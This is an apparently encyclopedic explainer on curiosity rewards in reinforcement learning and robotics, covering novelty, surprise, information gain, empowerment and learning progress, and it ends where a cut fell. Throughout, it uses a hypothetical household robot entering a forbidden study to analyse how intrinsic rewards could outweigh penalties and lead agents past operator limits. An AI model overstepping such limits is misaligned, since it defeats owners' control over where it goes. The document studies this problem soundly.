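# Curiosity in Learning Agents and Operator Limits: Whether Intrinsic Motivation Causes Unsanctioned Exploration, and How to Measure It

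## Curiosity as a reward for learning machines

Artificial curiosity is a family of machine learning methods that reward a program or robot for learning about its surroundings, whether or not it has a task. Researchers work on it in reinforcement learning, where a system improves by trial and error, and in developmental robotics, which builds robots on models of how infants learn. The first such methods date from around 1990, and much of their vocabulary comes from psychologists who had tried for decades to explain why well-fed rats explore mazes. The methods are meant to produce useful learning, but a machine rewarded for finding things out may go where its owner does not want it.

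### Learning from reward

A reinforcement-learning system consists of an agent, which learns and chooses, and an environment, which is everything the agent acts on. Time runs in steps. At each step the agent observes the state of the environment, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, traces the simplest algorithms to a commonsense idea: when an improvement follows an action, strengthen the tendency to repeat that action. The rule that links observed states to actions is the policy, and learning means adjusting the policy so that it brings in more reward. The usual quantity to maximise is the expected value of

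r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Because the sum runs over the future, an agent may give up some reward now to reach a larger one later.

The designer usually bases the reward on a measure of success at a particular task, such as the score in a game or the distance left to a goal. This reward for doing what the designer or operator wants is called extrinsic reward. It works well when it comes often, because an agent that starts out knowing nothing first has to find rewarded behaviour by chance. If almost every action is rewarded, occasional random actions are enough.

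Learning agents struggle when rewards are rare. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2019) uses the standard example, the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The player moves between rooms picking up keys and torches, and gets a reward only for finding an object or reaching a room's exit, which takes a long and exact sequence of moves. If a reward required twenty exact moves, with four options for each move, random play would find it about once in a trillion attempts. Until then the agent would receive only zero rewards, which give it no information about how to improve.

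A designer can add intermediate rewards as hints, but Aubret and colleagues point out that this takes expert knowledge and often produces unexpected errors. To reward each step towards a destination properly, the designer must already know the shortest path, which is what the agent is meant to find. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, also argue that writing a separate reward function for each task would be daunting, because a robot that learns throughout its life should eventually perform thousands of them. People are also poor judges of which simpler exercises would help a robot, since a task that looks easier to a person can be harder for the machine.

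The alternative is intrinsic reward, which the agent computes from its own experience or learning, for instance from how new a situation is, without reference to an assigned task. The learning algorithm treats it the same way as extrinsic reward. Aubret and colleagues compare two students doing the same mathematics homework, one because it is interesting and the other for the grade. The distinction depends on why the student does the work, not on where the reward physically comes from. Barto makes the same point about machines. In reinforcement learning, the "agent" is only the component that learns from reward, so the component that issues the reward can sit inside the same robot, much as an animal's reward signals arise in its own brain.

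Baldassarre (2019), in *Intrinsic Motivations and Open-ended Learning*, observes that an extrinsic reward marks something immediately useful, because the user's goal has just been met, whereas an intrinsic reward marks knowledge or skill that becomes useful later, if ever. Extrinsic motivations such as hunger also return after they are satisfied, whereas curiosity about a particular fact tends to go away permanently once the animal or robot has learned it, unless it forgets.

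### From rats to robots

In the first half of the twentieth century, the psychologist Clark Hull developed an influential theory that all behaviour serves bodily needs such as hunger and thirst, either directly or through learned associations. The theory did not explain exploration well. Barto recounts that rhesus monkeys worked for hours at mechanical puzzles with no food on offer, and that under some conditions hungry rats explored unfamiliar spaces before eating.

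In a 1930 study reprinted in Warden's *Animal Motivation*, H. W. Nissen tested whether rats would cross an electrified grid to reach a box of pathways and corners containing wood shavings, blocks, corks and a rubber mat. The twenty male rats had plenty of food, water and exercise beforehand. Each was tested for twenty minutes and spent about ten seconds in the box after each crossing before Nissen took it out. The rats crossed an average of six times each. By comparison, rats that were not hungry crossed for food 2.7 times on average, and rats that were not thirsty crossed for water 3.7 times. Nissen thought the result suggested an exploratory drive but did not prove it, since the differences fell short of full statistical reliability. He also could not exclude the possibility that the rats crossed because the box had more room to run about than the other compartments, though he thought this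 unlikely. In preliminary trials, rats with no earlier access to the box often made no attempt to cross.

In the decades that followed, Daniel Berlyne identified novelty, surprise, incongruity and complexity as the properties that set off exploration. He also held that moderate amounts of these attract people most, because very familiar things are boring and wholly unfamiliar ones are confusing or unpleasant. *The psychology and neuroscience of curiosity* (Kidd and Hayden, 2015) describes later experiments that fit this view. Infants attended most to sounds moderately different from those they knew, and adults were most curious about trivia questions when they had some idea of the answer but weren't confident in it.

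Kidd and Hayden also report that psychologists have no agreed definition of curiosity. An observer often cannot tell whether an animal seeks information for its own sake or because it expects to use it. A monkey that works for a look at its surroundings may be checking for something useful. The problem is smaller for a machine, at least in principle, because an engineer can read the reward function and delete the curiosity term.

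Jürgen Schmidhuber turned the idea into a working reward at the start of the 1990s. His design has two neural networks: a world model, which predicts what will follow from the agent's actions, and a controller, which chooses those actions. The world model learns to reduce its prediction errors, while the controller earns reward when those errors are large, so it learns to seek out situations that the model predicts badly. As the model improves on some part of the world, the reward there shrinks and the controller moves on, which Schmidhuber called boredom. *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity (1990)* (2019), Schmidhuber's retrospective on this work, describes the aim as replacing naive strategies such as random action.

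Rewarding an agent for prediction errors has a flaw, which Schmidhuber (1991) described and tried to repair in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*. Some events remain unpredictable however long the agent studies them, so it will keep returning to them for reward though it learns nothing. The 1991 system therefore rewarded improvement in the reliability of the model's predictions. Schmidhuber tested it in a simulated two-dimensional world of 100 states, where some of the environment's reactions were random and others followed a rule. The model's error on the predictable reactions fell up to ten times faster than under random search, because the agent soon concentrated on the states where it could still learn something. This world was very small, so the size of the gain may not carry over to larger ones.

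At each step, the 1991 algorithm adds the curiosity reward to any external reward and learns from the total. Neither reward takes priority except by being larger.

Over the next fifteen years, roboticists took up the idea, with infants as their model. Oudeyer and colleagues note that a child in its first year will often ignore the toy an adult has chosen and play with keys or a magazine. The early curiosity systems had run on abstract problems, and Oudeyer and colleagues doubted that they would work in a real room. In their thought experiment, a robot drawn to unpredictability might discover that running fast into a wall produces a different bounce each time, and keep doing it. They warned that such behaviour could "sometimes even be dangerous", an early statement of the worry that curiosity and safety may conflict. They placed their own robot on a baby's play mat among objects and rewarded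 it for learning progress, the rate at which its predictions improved. It began with easy activities and shifted to harder ones.

From 2004, Barto and colleagues used intrinsic rewards to help agents build reusable skills. They drew on the psychologist Robert White, who argued in 1959 that play and exploration serve competence, the ability to deal effectively with one's surroundings. Curiosity can therefore reward an agent for learning to control the world, as in Barto's work, as well as for improving its model of the world, as in Schmidhuber's. Mainstream machine learning researchers adopted intrinsic rewards more widely once deep neural networks had made reinforcement learning practical on images.

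Applications have mostly remained in the laboratory, though some are aimed at practical tasks. In *Intrinsic motivation and episodic memories for robot exploration of high-dimensional sensory spaces*, Schillaci, Pico Villalpando and colleagues (2020) used a curiosity reward to steer the camera of a simulated robot for very small farms. The robot chose among a fixed set of target views according to how fast its predictions were changing. The researchers hope such a camera will eventually find parts of a plant that leaves hide from a camera following a preset path.

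### Exploring first, working later

The wider goal is open-ended learning, in which a robot keeps acquiring knowledge and skills without an assigned task. Because the benefit of intrinsic reward comes later, researchers can't judge it while the robot explores, so they divide the robot's life into two phases. The robot first explores without a task, then has to carry out tasks in the same environment, and its success at them measures what it learned earlier. Baldassarre compares the phases to childhood and adulthood, and notes that in practice they often overlap, as when a robot learns to handle an object while carrying out a task.

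Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues (2024), in *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots*, write the aim of the first phase as

θ* = arg max over θ of E[R(g)], with g drawn from τ.

Here θ is the set of adjustable parameters in the robot's controller, g is a task, τ is the range of tasks a user might set in that environment, and R(g) is the reward the robot collects on task g. In words, the robot should use its free time to become as good as possible, on average, at the tasks people may later give it, without knowing what those tasks will be.

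*REAL-X* (Cartoni, Montella and colleagues, 2020) describes a benchmark that puts the scheme into practice. A simulated robot arm stands at a table with a shelf and up to three objects: a cube, a tomato can and a mustard bottle. For 15 million simulation steps, about 20.8 hours of simulated time, the robot can act freely, with no tasks or rewards. In the hardest version, it also has no built-in notion of what an object is. It then faces 50 tasks. In each, the robot is shown an arrangement of the objects, the objects are moved, and it has 50 seconds to restore the arrangement. An object in exactly the right place scores 1, and one that is 10 centimetres off scores 0.25. The robot can still learn during the test, but 50 seconds is too short for that to help much. Cartoni and colleagues' systems were the first to beat chance.

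The arm and table stand in for a kitchen, where the intended benefit is easiest to see. No manufacturer can foresee every kitchen's layout and contents, but a robot that practises on the spot could learn how the drawers and jars there behave and then tidy up on request, without an engineer writing a reward for each chore. Cartoni and colleagues claim that such a system could in principle serve any goal relevant to its users, in any environment. Baldassarre and colleagues are more cautious. Most of what a robot learns at a laboratory table will be relevant to the test, because there is little else to learn there. In a real home the things to learn are practically endless, so a robot guided only by curiosity may become expert at tasks its users don't need.

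### The robot and the closed study

They also warn that a curious robot might search a personal bag, break fragile things while handling them, or "enter a forbidden room". They report no experiment in which a robot did any of these things.

A forbidden room will serve as a running example. A family gets a household robot and leaves it to learn for a few days before giving it any work. It is allowed to explore the kitchen, hall, living room and bedrooms. The study is off limits, perhaps because it contains confidential papers. Its door is closed, but the robot can open it. The ban is an operator limit, a restriction set by whoever is responsible for the agent, and entering the study would be unsanctioned exploration.

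The two-phase scheme does not determine whether the robot will enter the study. If the family will never ask for anything in the study, τ contains no tasks there, and time spent inside is wasted even by the scheme's own measure. But the robot does not know τ while it explores. Unless it is given the ban in some other form, it will treat the study as another room where a future task might be.

Seeing the robot in the study does not show that the curiosity reward caused it to go in. A robot that picks its moves at random will also try door handles sooner or later, and one that has learned to fetch books may go in because the books are there. A crossing is curiosity-driven if it would not have happened without the intrinsic reward, so showing cause requires comparing robots with and without that reward.

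A robot without the reward may barely leave its charging station, so it would stay out of the study for the same reason it stays out of the kitchen. Counting only entries into the study would therefore make curiosity look worse than it is. A fair measure also has to account for how much each robot explores and learns in the permitted rooms. Nissen faced a similar problem with the rats, whose six crossings meant little until there were other groups to compare them with.

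The answer may well depend on the curiosity reward. If the robot is rewarded for novelty, the bonus for the other rooms shrinks as they become familiar, which could make the study the most attractive place left. If it is rewarded for learning progress, it may have little reason to open the door until it has experienced some of what is behind it, much as Nissen's rats often ignored a box they had never entered. If it is rewarded for surprise, it might spend days watching a flickering television in the living room.

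Whether the limit works also depends on its form. A lock that the robot cannot open stops it regardless of its reward. If the family relies on a penalty for entering, a large enough curiosity reward can outweigh the penalty, because the two are added together. A spoken instruction has no effect unless some part of the robot turns it into a change of policy.

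## Rewards for novelty, surprise, information and control

Whether a curious robot heads for a closed door depends on what its reward measures. Engineers mostly use four measures: how rarely the agent has encountered a situation (novelty), how badly it predicted what happened (surprise), how much an observation changed its world model (information gain), and how much influence its actions have (empowerment). In *From Curiosity to Competence*, Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025) class novelty and information gain as curiosity, but empowerment as competence, the drive to control things rather than learn about them. For each measure, a weight sets how much the signal counts relative to any extrinsic reward.

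### Novelty

The simplest novelty bonus comes from counting:

bonus = β / √N(s, a)

Here N(s, a) is the number of times the agent has taken action a in state s, and the positive number β sets the strength of the bonus. Some versions count only visits to the state, and some use 1/N instead of 1/√N. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) gives a statistical reason for the square root. The error of an estimate from N samples shrinks roughly as 1/√N, so the bonus follows the agent's uncertainty about what the action does. According to *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), this bonus strikes a nearly optimal balance between exploring and using what the agent knows, even in very random environments, as long as the states are few enough to list.

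A robot with a camera can't list them. It almost never receives exactly the same image twice, so N is nearly always zero and everything looks equally new. Bellemare and colleagues therefore estimate a "pseudo-count" from a density model, a program that assigns a probability to each image on the basis of the images so far. Let ρ be the probability of an image before the agent sees it, and ρ′ the probability the model would give it after one more sighting. With true counts, ρ would equal N/n and ρ′ would equal (N + 1)/(n + 1), where n is the total number of images. Solving the two equations for N gives

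N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ).

For example, if seeing an image once raises its probability from 10% to about 10.9%, the agent treats the image as if it had seen it about ten times. A place the robot has never visited can have a pseudo-count above zero if it resembles places it knows. An agent with this bonus learned to get through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level of the game Montezuma's Revenge within 50 million frames. Most earlier agents scored close to zero in the game.

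A second way to estimate novelty does without a density model. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, use two neural networks:

1. The engineer creates the first network, the target, with random weights and never trains it. It turns each image into a list of numbers. The numbers mean nothing, but the same image always gives the same list.
2. The second network, the predictor, learns to reproduce the target's output on the images the agent has collected.
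3. When a new image x arrives, the agent computes ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖², the squared distance between the predictor's list f̂(x) and the target's list f(x). That distance is the intrinsic reward.
4. The predictor then trains on x, so x and images like it bring less reward next time.

The method works because neural networks make larger errors on inputs unlike those they have trained on. To check this, Burda and colleagues trained a predictor on many handwritten zeros mixed with a varying number of examples of another digit. The more examples of that digit it had trained on, the smaller its error on new ones. They also considered the objection that a good enough training procedure might find a predictor that copies the target perfectly on every possible image, so that even new images would produce no error. Ordinary training did not find such a predictor in the digit test.

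In Montezuma's Revenge, agents with this reward and no access to the score regularly found more than half the rooms, and one run found 21. But the reward has no natural unit, and *Flipping Coins* notes that it is unclear how fast the reward falls as visits accumulate. Both problems make it harder to set a penalty large enough to outweigh the reward.

### Surprise, and the 2018 study of curiosity alone

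Surprise depends on what the agent expected to happen next:

r = −log p(φ(xₜ₊₁) | xₜ, aₜ)

Here xₜ is the observation at step t, aₜ is the action, φ(x) is a compressed description of an observation, and p is the probability the world model assigned to the outcome. An outcome predicted with certainty brings no reward, and the reward grows as the outcome becomes less probable. In practice the world model usually outputs a single prediction f(xₜ, aₜ), and the reward is the squared distance between that prediction and φ(xₜ₊₁). Random network distillation also rewards prediction error, but its predictor describes the current observation rather than forecasting the next one.

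*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) was the first systematic study of what agents do when surprise is their only reward. It covered 54 simulated environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., a juggling task, a walking four-legged ant, a two-player Pong game and two three-dimensional mazes. The agents saw only the screen. Burda and colleagues used the score only to evaluate the agents afterwards, and they removed the signal that a game had ended because it can reveal information about the task.

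The study compared four choices of φ. Predicting raw pixels worked badly everywhere, probably because small irrelevant details dominated the error. Features from a random, untrained network and "inverse dynamics" features both did surprisingly well. Inverse dynamics features come from a network trained to work out which action the agent took between two images, so they mostly describe things the agent can affect. Features from a variational autoencoder, a network trained to compress images, also did well but were less stable.

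Without being rewarded for points, curious agents with inverse dynamics features scored more than a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games, and those with random features did so in 70%. Random play is a weak baseline, and in some games, including Atlantis and Ice Hockey, a curious agent did worse. One agent discovered 11 levels of Super Mario Bros. When both Pong players were curious, their rallies grew long enough to break the game emulator.

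Burda and colleagues suggest that game design largely explains why curiosity and score tend to agree. Designers lay out a game so that a player who keeps looking for something new also makes progress. Homes aren't designed this way. The experiments also set no limits on where an agent could go, so they show curiosity matching the aims of a designer who wants the player to see everything, whereas the family with the closed study wants the agent to stay out of a room.

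Another experiment tested whether rewarding surprise helps agents complete a task. In a nine-room maze with a single reward in the last room, agents trained on that reward alone never found it, while agents that also received a surprise reward typically learned to reach it every time.

### Information gain

Surprise is large whenever the agent predicts badly, whether or not it can learn from the mistake. Information gain measures the learning:

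IG = D( p(θ | data, s, a, s′) ‖ p(θ | data) )

Here θ stands for the parameters of the world model, and "data" for everything the agent has experienced so far. The first distribution is what the agent believes about θ after observing that action a in state s led to state s′, and the second is what it believed before. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(θ) log(P(θ)/Q(θ)), which is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different.

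Suppose the robot finds a wall switch and thinks it equally likely that the switch works the hall lamp or does nothing. It presses the switch and the lamp lights. The surprise is 1 bit, because the robot gave this outcome a probability of one half. The information gain is also 1 bit, because the robot has settled a question with two equally likely answers. A second press brings neither. Now suppose the robot repeatedly tosses a coin it already knows to be fair. Every toss brings 1 bit of surprise but no information gain.

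Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, prove that information gain shrinks to zero as data accumulate, provided that the agent's initial beliefs do not rule out the truth and the randomness takes a standard form. Prediction error carries no such guarantee. They also point out a practical difficulty: the agent can compute the gain only "in retrospect", after it has seen s′. For planning it needs the expected information gain,

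EIG(s, a) = H[p(s′ | s, a)] − E_θ H[p(s′ | s, a, θ)],

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and E_θ is an average over the models the agent still considers possible. The first term is the agent's total uncertainty about what the action will do. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if it knew the correct model. For the untested switch the difference is 1 − 0 = 1 bit, and for the coin it is 1 − 1 = 0. Engineers usually approximate this by training several world models on the same data and measuring how far their predictions disagree.

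Novelty and information gain are more closely related than their formulas suggest. For a model of how often images occur, Bellemare and colleagues prove that the information gain from an image is at most 1/N̂. The usual novelty bonus falls only as 1/√N̂, so information gain can fade much sooner. They cite a 2009 result by Kolter and Ng that an algorithm whose bonus shrinks as fast as 1/N explores too little to guarantee nearly optimal behaviour. An agent whose bonus for a room fades quickly may therefore miss things worth learning.

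### Empowerment

Klyubin and colleagues introduced empowerment in 2005. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) gives their definition as

E = max I(A₁, …, Aₙ ; Oₙ),

where A₁ to Aₙ are the agent's next n actions and Oₙ is the observation that follows them. I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the observation. The maximum runs over all the ways the agent could distribute its choices among the possible action sequences. With n = 1, it measures how far the next action determines the next state.

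*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes empowerment more simply, as the number of distinct states into which the agent can reliably steer the world. An agent that can steer it into any of eight states equally well has an empowerment of log₂ 8 = 3 bits, and an agent whose actions have no effect has an empowerment of zero.

Empowerment uses the maximum mutual information over all ways of choosing actions because a uniform choice can understate how much control an agent has. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) gives the example of an agent with 100 actions, of which 99 have the same effect and one has a different effect. If the agent chose uniformly, the mutual information would be only about 0.05 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), as though it had almost no choice. Its empowerment is 0.69 nats, or 1 bit, because it can choose between two outcomes.

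Empowerment can be high even if the agent never uses its influence. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, compare it to owning a corkscrew, which most people would rather have than not, even with no bottle to open. They say that empowerment is "not designed to *explore*" and treat it as a complement to curiosity, because it gives an agent no reason to leave a place where it has plenty of influence, even if the agent knows little about its environment. Mantiuk and colleagues observed this in a small grid world, where an agent rewarded only for empowerment stayed where it started.

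### The noisy television

The flaw that Schmidhuber found in rewarding prediction errors is now best known from a thought experiment about an agent that can't stop watching television static. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) describes the mistake as confusing epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data and shrinks with experience, with aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the world and does not shrink. It also distinguishes a television that is already on from one that the agent switches on itself.

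A reward for surprise is the most exposed to noise, because it never falls below the noise level. In the large-scale study, Burda and colleagues added a television to the maze, along with an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, though some agents still reached the goal consistently after long training. "Exploration by Random Network Distillation" tested another source of noise by making Montezuma's Revenge sometimes repeat the agent's previous action at random. An agent rewarded for surprise ended up moving back and forth between two rooms, because it could not predict whether its next step would take it across the boundary. Its final average score was 400, compared with 8,152 for random network distillation.

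Static may still be a problem for random network distillation because it provides an endless supply of new images, even though the target's output for any given image is fixed and the predictor can learn it. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, tested this in a grid of 900 cells. Each cell in one half always showed the same pattern of 200 black or white pixels, while cells in the other half showed a new random pattern on every visit. After 35,000 steps, they measured the error in each agent's world model on the half with fixed patterns.

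| Reward | Late steps spent in learnable half | Final error there |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Surprise | about 0% | 7.11 |
| Random network distillation, given the pattern | 1.3% | 6.84 |
| Visit count | 58.7% | 5.59 |
| None (random moves) | 42.6% | 2.35 |
| Random network distillation, given the position | 52.8% | 2.22 |

The engineer's choice of inputs to the novelty estimate therefore matters as much as the choice of method. The noisy cells soon become familiar to an agent that judges novelty by position, but they always seem new to one that judges it by appearance.

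The visit-count agent learned much less than the random agent, which is odd because it spent more of its late steps in the learnable half. Bhaskara and Wang attribute the result to the time it wasted on noisy cells, but that can't be the whole explanation. Random movement could also reach the learnable half easily, because the grid had no obstacles and the agents started next to that half.

In theory, rewarding information gain keeps an agent from fixating on the television, but this is less reliable in practice. Hou and colleagues used a simulated car on a hill and added an action that froze the car and returned a random observation. Adding the action reduced the share of possible situations the agent visited from 91% to 61% when the reward was disagreement among several models, the usual approximation of information gain, and from 91% to 13% when it was surprise computed on inverse dynamics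 features. Those features are supposed to filter out whatever the agent can't affect, but here the agent's own action triggered the noise.

Mantiuk and colleagues also found that agents rewarded for information gain fixated on patches of slippery ice and on walls that moved at random. For one of their agents, the cause may be the reward formula, which compared the agent's prediction of the current state with what it inferred after seeing that state, rather than comparing two versions of its world model. By that measure, a coin toss is always informative, because looking at the coin reveals which way it landed.

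An agent rewarded for empowerment, by contrast, tends to avoid both static and slippery ice. Static adds nothing to the number of outcomes the agent can choose between, and slippery ice reduces it.

### What the closed study is worth

The four signals differ in what they offer the household robot at each stage:

| Signal | Before the first entry | At the first entry | After many entries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
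| Novelty bonus | Nothing received; the untried door has the largest possible bonus if the robot counts actions | High, but lower if the estimate generalises and the room resembles others | Falls towards zero, unless the robot judges by appearance and the room keeps changing |
| Surprise | Nothing received | High if the robot predicted the room wrongly | Falls to the level of whatever is random in the room |
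| Information gain | The expected gain can already be high | High if the room teaches the robot something | Falls to zero in theory |
| Empowerment | Reward for being able to open the door | Depends on what the robot can do inside | Does not fall with familiarity |

The first column matters most to the family, because the robot breaks the rule the first time it enters the room. The robot can't receive a reward for seeing the inside of a room it has never entered, so the reward can cause it to enter the first time only if it anticipates the reward.

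Some robots store a separate value for each place and update it only on arrival. For such a robot, the study has no special value until the robot has wandered in by accident. The intrinsic reward would then explain the later entries but not the first, except to the extent that the reward had made the robot wander more.

Most modern agents use neural networks, which generalise. If opening the kitchen door and then the bedroom doors brought a burst of reward, the network will probably predict the same for the similar-looking study door. But the network that measures novelty also generalises, and may rate the study as similar to the other rooms once the robot is inside. The predicted reward that drew the robot in can therefore be larger than the reward it receives, and an engineer who recorded only the rewards inside the study would underestimate how strongly the robot was drawn to it.

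A robot that plans with expected information gain will be attracted to a closed door with unknown contents before it has ever entered, even if it has encountered no similar doors. It needs only several world models that disagree about what is behind the door, which makes such a door close to an ideal target.

Once the robot has entered the study, the issue is how often it returns. Ady, Günther and colleagues (2022) argue in *Prototyping three key properties of specific curiosity in computational reinforcement learning* that intrinsic rewards differ from human curiosity in this respect. A person who wonders what is written on the far side of a mug turns it round, reads it and stops, whereas a reward for reaching a situation encourages the agent to go back to it. With a bonus of β/√N, the tenth entry into the study still earns about 32% of the reward for the first. Ady and colleagues built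 a simple agent that heads straight for a target and stops seeking it once it gets there, but they specified by hand what would make the agent curious and where the answer would be.

An empowerment reward may pay a robot in the hall for being able to open the study door, even if it never goes in, because access gives it more options. If the family locked the door, that reward would fall, whether or not the papers inside offered any reward themselves.

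### What is not curiosity

Two other mechanisms can also take a robot through the door, and engineers often use them alongside an intrinsic reward. The first is random action. Under the common ε-greedy rule, the agent picks a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action it currently estimates to be best. The random choices ignore what the agent has already tried, so they don't favor new places over familiar ones.

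The second is optimism about untried options. The engineer sets the agent's initial estimates too high, so every untried action looks promising until experience corrects the estimates. Such an agent opens the study because it expects to find something useful for its task, and it would have no reason to look if it knew the room was useless. Optimism overlaps with novelty, since the count bonus began as a way to treat uncertain actions optimistically, but the two can perform very differently. Bellemare and colleagues tried optimistic starting values on five hard Atari games and found that they helped in Freeway but did about as well as no bonus in the other four.

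Both mechanisms make it harder to test whether curiosity caused a crossing, because they remain when the intrinsic reward is removed. A fair comparison therefore has to give both robots the same rate of random action and the same starting estimates. Bhaskara and Wang did this in their grid, where every agent that learned from a reward began with identical values and made 30% of its moves at random.

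## Rewards for learning progress in developmental robotics

Developmental roboticists have mostly preferred to reward learning progress, in a robot's skills as well as in its predictions. One reason is the noisy television problem. Baranes and Oudeyer (2009) give a broader reason in *R-IAC*: a robot with many motors and sensors could try far more things than it will ever have time to practise, and some of them it could never learn, such as controlling the weather with gestures. Rewarding error works well when the robot can learn everything around it and the noise is the same everywhere, but Oudeyer and colleagues point out that real rooms aren't like this. A robot rewarded for reducing its errors gets little reward from hopeless activities, where the error stays high, or from mastered ones, where the error is already low.

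### Comparing like with like

To measure a fall in error, the robot has to compare its error at two moments, and the result depends on which moments it compares. Some early systems compared the current error rate with the rate just before, regardless of what the robot had been doing. *The Playground Experiment* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and colleagues, 2004) explains how this method fails when a robot faces a television showing static. With its eyes open, the robot predicts badly. When it closes them, it sees only black, which is easy to predict, so its error drops sharply although it has learned nothing. It can earn reward indefinitely by opening and closing its eyes.

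Schmidhuber's 1991 system compared errors in exactly the same situation, before and after one more experience of it. This worked in a small grid of separate states. But a physical robot never meets numerically the same situation twice, and Oudeyer and colleagues add that a single before-and-after comparison is sensitive to chance. They wanted to compare similar situations, and to average over many errors. Oudeyer and Kaplan, in *Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity*, had presented a method for this in 2004, and the 2007 paper by Oudeyer and colleagues describes it in full. At each step the program does the following:

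1. It stores what the robot sensed, what it did and what it sensed next.
2. It files this experience in a region, a group of similar situations and actions. At first one region covers everything. When a region holds too many experiences (50 in the 2004 experiment), the program cuts it in two at some value of one sensor or motor setting. It chooses the cut that makes the outcomes within each half as alike as possible.
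3. Each region has its own predictor, so that learning one activity doesn't overwrite another. In the experiments the predictor simply found the most similar stored experience and predicted the same outcome.
4. The program adds the squared prediction error to the region's list of past errors.
5. It calculates the region's learning progress from that list.
6. It considers a set of possible next actions, finds the region each belongs to, and picks the action whose region has the highest progress. In a fixed share of cases, typically 35% in the 2007 paper, it picks an action at random instead.

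The formula in step 5 is

progress = Ē(t − τ) − Ē(t).

Ē(t) is the average of the region's most recent errors, and Ē(t − τ) is the same average τ steps earlier. Progress is positive when errors are falling and negative when they are rising. In the 2007 system, the average typically covered about 25 errors and τ was 15. The count t advances only when the robot does something in that region, so if the robot leaves an activity for a day, the comparison resumes where it stopped when the robot returns.

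The regions together cover every possible action, including those the robot has never tried, and when a region splits, both halves inherit its list of errors. An untried action therefore starts with the progress score of the region it falls in.

Oudeyer and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated two-wheeled robot that shared a room with a toy. The toy responded to the pitch of sounds the robot made. One range of pitches made the toy move at random, so the robot could not predict the distance between them. A second range made the toy jump to the robot, so the distance was always about zero. A third made the toy stop, so the distance depended on how the robot drove its wheels. The robot could learn to predict this too, but it was harder.

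For about 250 steps the robot made all kinds of sounds. It then concentrated on the sounds that made the toy jump, and once it could predict those, it moved on to the sounds that made the toy stop. The second shift depended partly on luck. The program had at first grouped the "stop" sounds with the "random" ones, and the error in that shared region was rising, so the robot seldom chose it. But the robot's occasional random actions kept adding experiences there until the region split, and the program could then measure the falling error for the "stop" sounds separately.

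Because the curious robot spent time on easy sounds first, a robot that acted entirely at random was better at predicting the effects of the "stop" sounds for roughly the first 3,000 actions. The curious robot then overtook it, and over 100 runs it reached its final accuracy about 2.6 times sooner.

### The Playground Experiment

Oudeyer and colleagues ran the best-known test on a baby's play mat. The robot, a Sony AIBO shaped like a small dog, had one toy it could bite and another it could hit with its leg. It could not walk, but it could turn its head, strike with a leg, or crouch and bite in the direction it was facing. It controlled these movements by setting five numbers, such as the angle of the head and the strength of the strike. Three yes-or-no sensors detected whether it saw an object, whether it had something in its mouth, and whether something was swinging in front of it.

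The robot did not know at the start that biting works only on an object within reach, or that it had to look at a toy while bashing it to notice the toy move. If it had acted at random, nearly all its bites and blows would have had no effect. Each action took about a second, and the toys stopped moving before the next one began. One experiment lasted nearly a day.

The researchers recorded what share of the last 100 actions were bites, bashes or just looking. They also tracked which toy the robot faced, and how often a bite or bash succeeded. Random behaviour would have produced roughly flat curves, but these showed distinct peaks. In the run that the 2007 paper describes in detail, the robot went through the following phases after an initial period of random action:

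- It stopped biting and bashing and only moved its head.
- It bit in all directions, without aiming at the toy it could bite.
- It bashed, again without facing any particular object.
- It looked around one of the toys, learning how the toy entered and left its view.
- It bit the right toy, often successfully. This peak came twice.
- It bashed the right toy, often successfully.

To find out how typical this was, Oudeyer and colleagues recorded several thousand of the robot's actions, trained a program to imitate the play mat's responses, and ran the curious robot in this simulation 200 times. In 34% of runs, the robot followed the full sequence, looking first and trying each action without a suitable target before trying it with one. Every run included a period of repeated successful biting, and 78% included a period of repeated successful bashing. Some runs followed a different order, for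 example with bashing before biting. In the robot run that the 2004 paper describes, the robot during some periods aimed the right action at the right toy 30 times as often as it would have by chance.

No one had programmed the robot in the Playground Experiment to bite or bash a particular toy, so the experiment shows that learning progress can lead a robot to concentrate on one activity and then leave it for another. It is weaker evidence that this particular reward determines the order of activities, because it compared the robot only with random behaviour. In a later simulation, Tinker, Doya and Tani (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration*, rewarded a robot for unpredictable sensory results, varied movement and carrying out spoken commands. That robot also learned simple actions first, starting with watching an object, then moving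 near it, then touching its top, and much later pushing it. A robot can't push an object it hasn't found, so almost any reward that leads to learning might produce this order.

A distinctive feature of learning-progress rewards is that an activity stops being attractive once the robot has mastered it. Oudeyer and colleagues call a temporarily attractive activity a "progress niche". Whether an activity is a niche depends on the robot's body, its surroundings and what it has learned so far, so an engineer can't tell from a floor plan which room will attract the robot.

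### Regions that don't shrink, and goals the robot sets itself

The original method did less well in a larger space because it always chose the region with the most progress. When the program split a region that was interesting throughout, the robot explored one half and neglected the other. As the splitting continued, the robot concentrated on smaller and smaller pieces.

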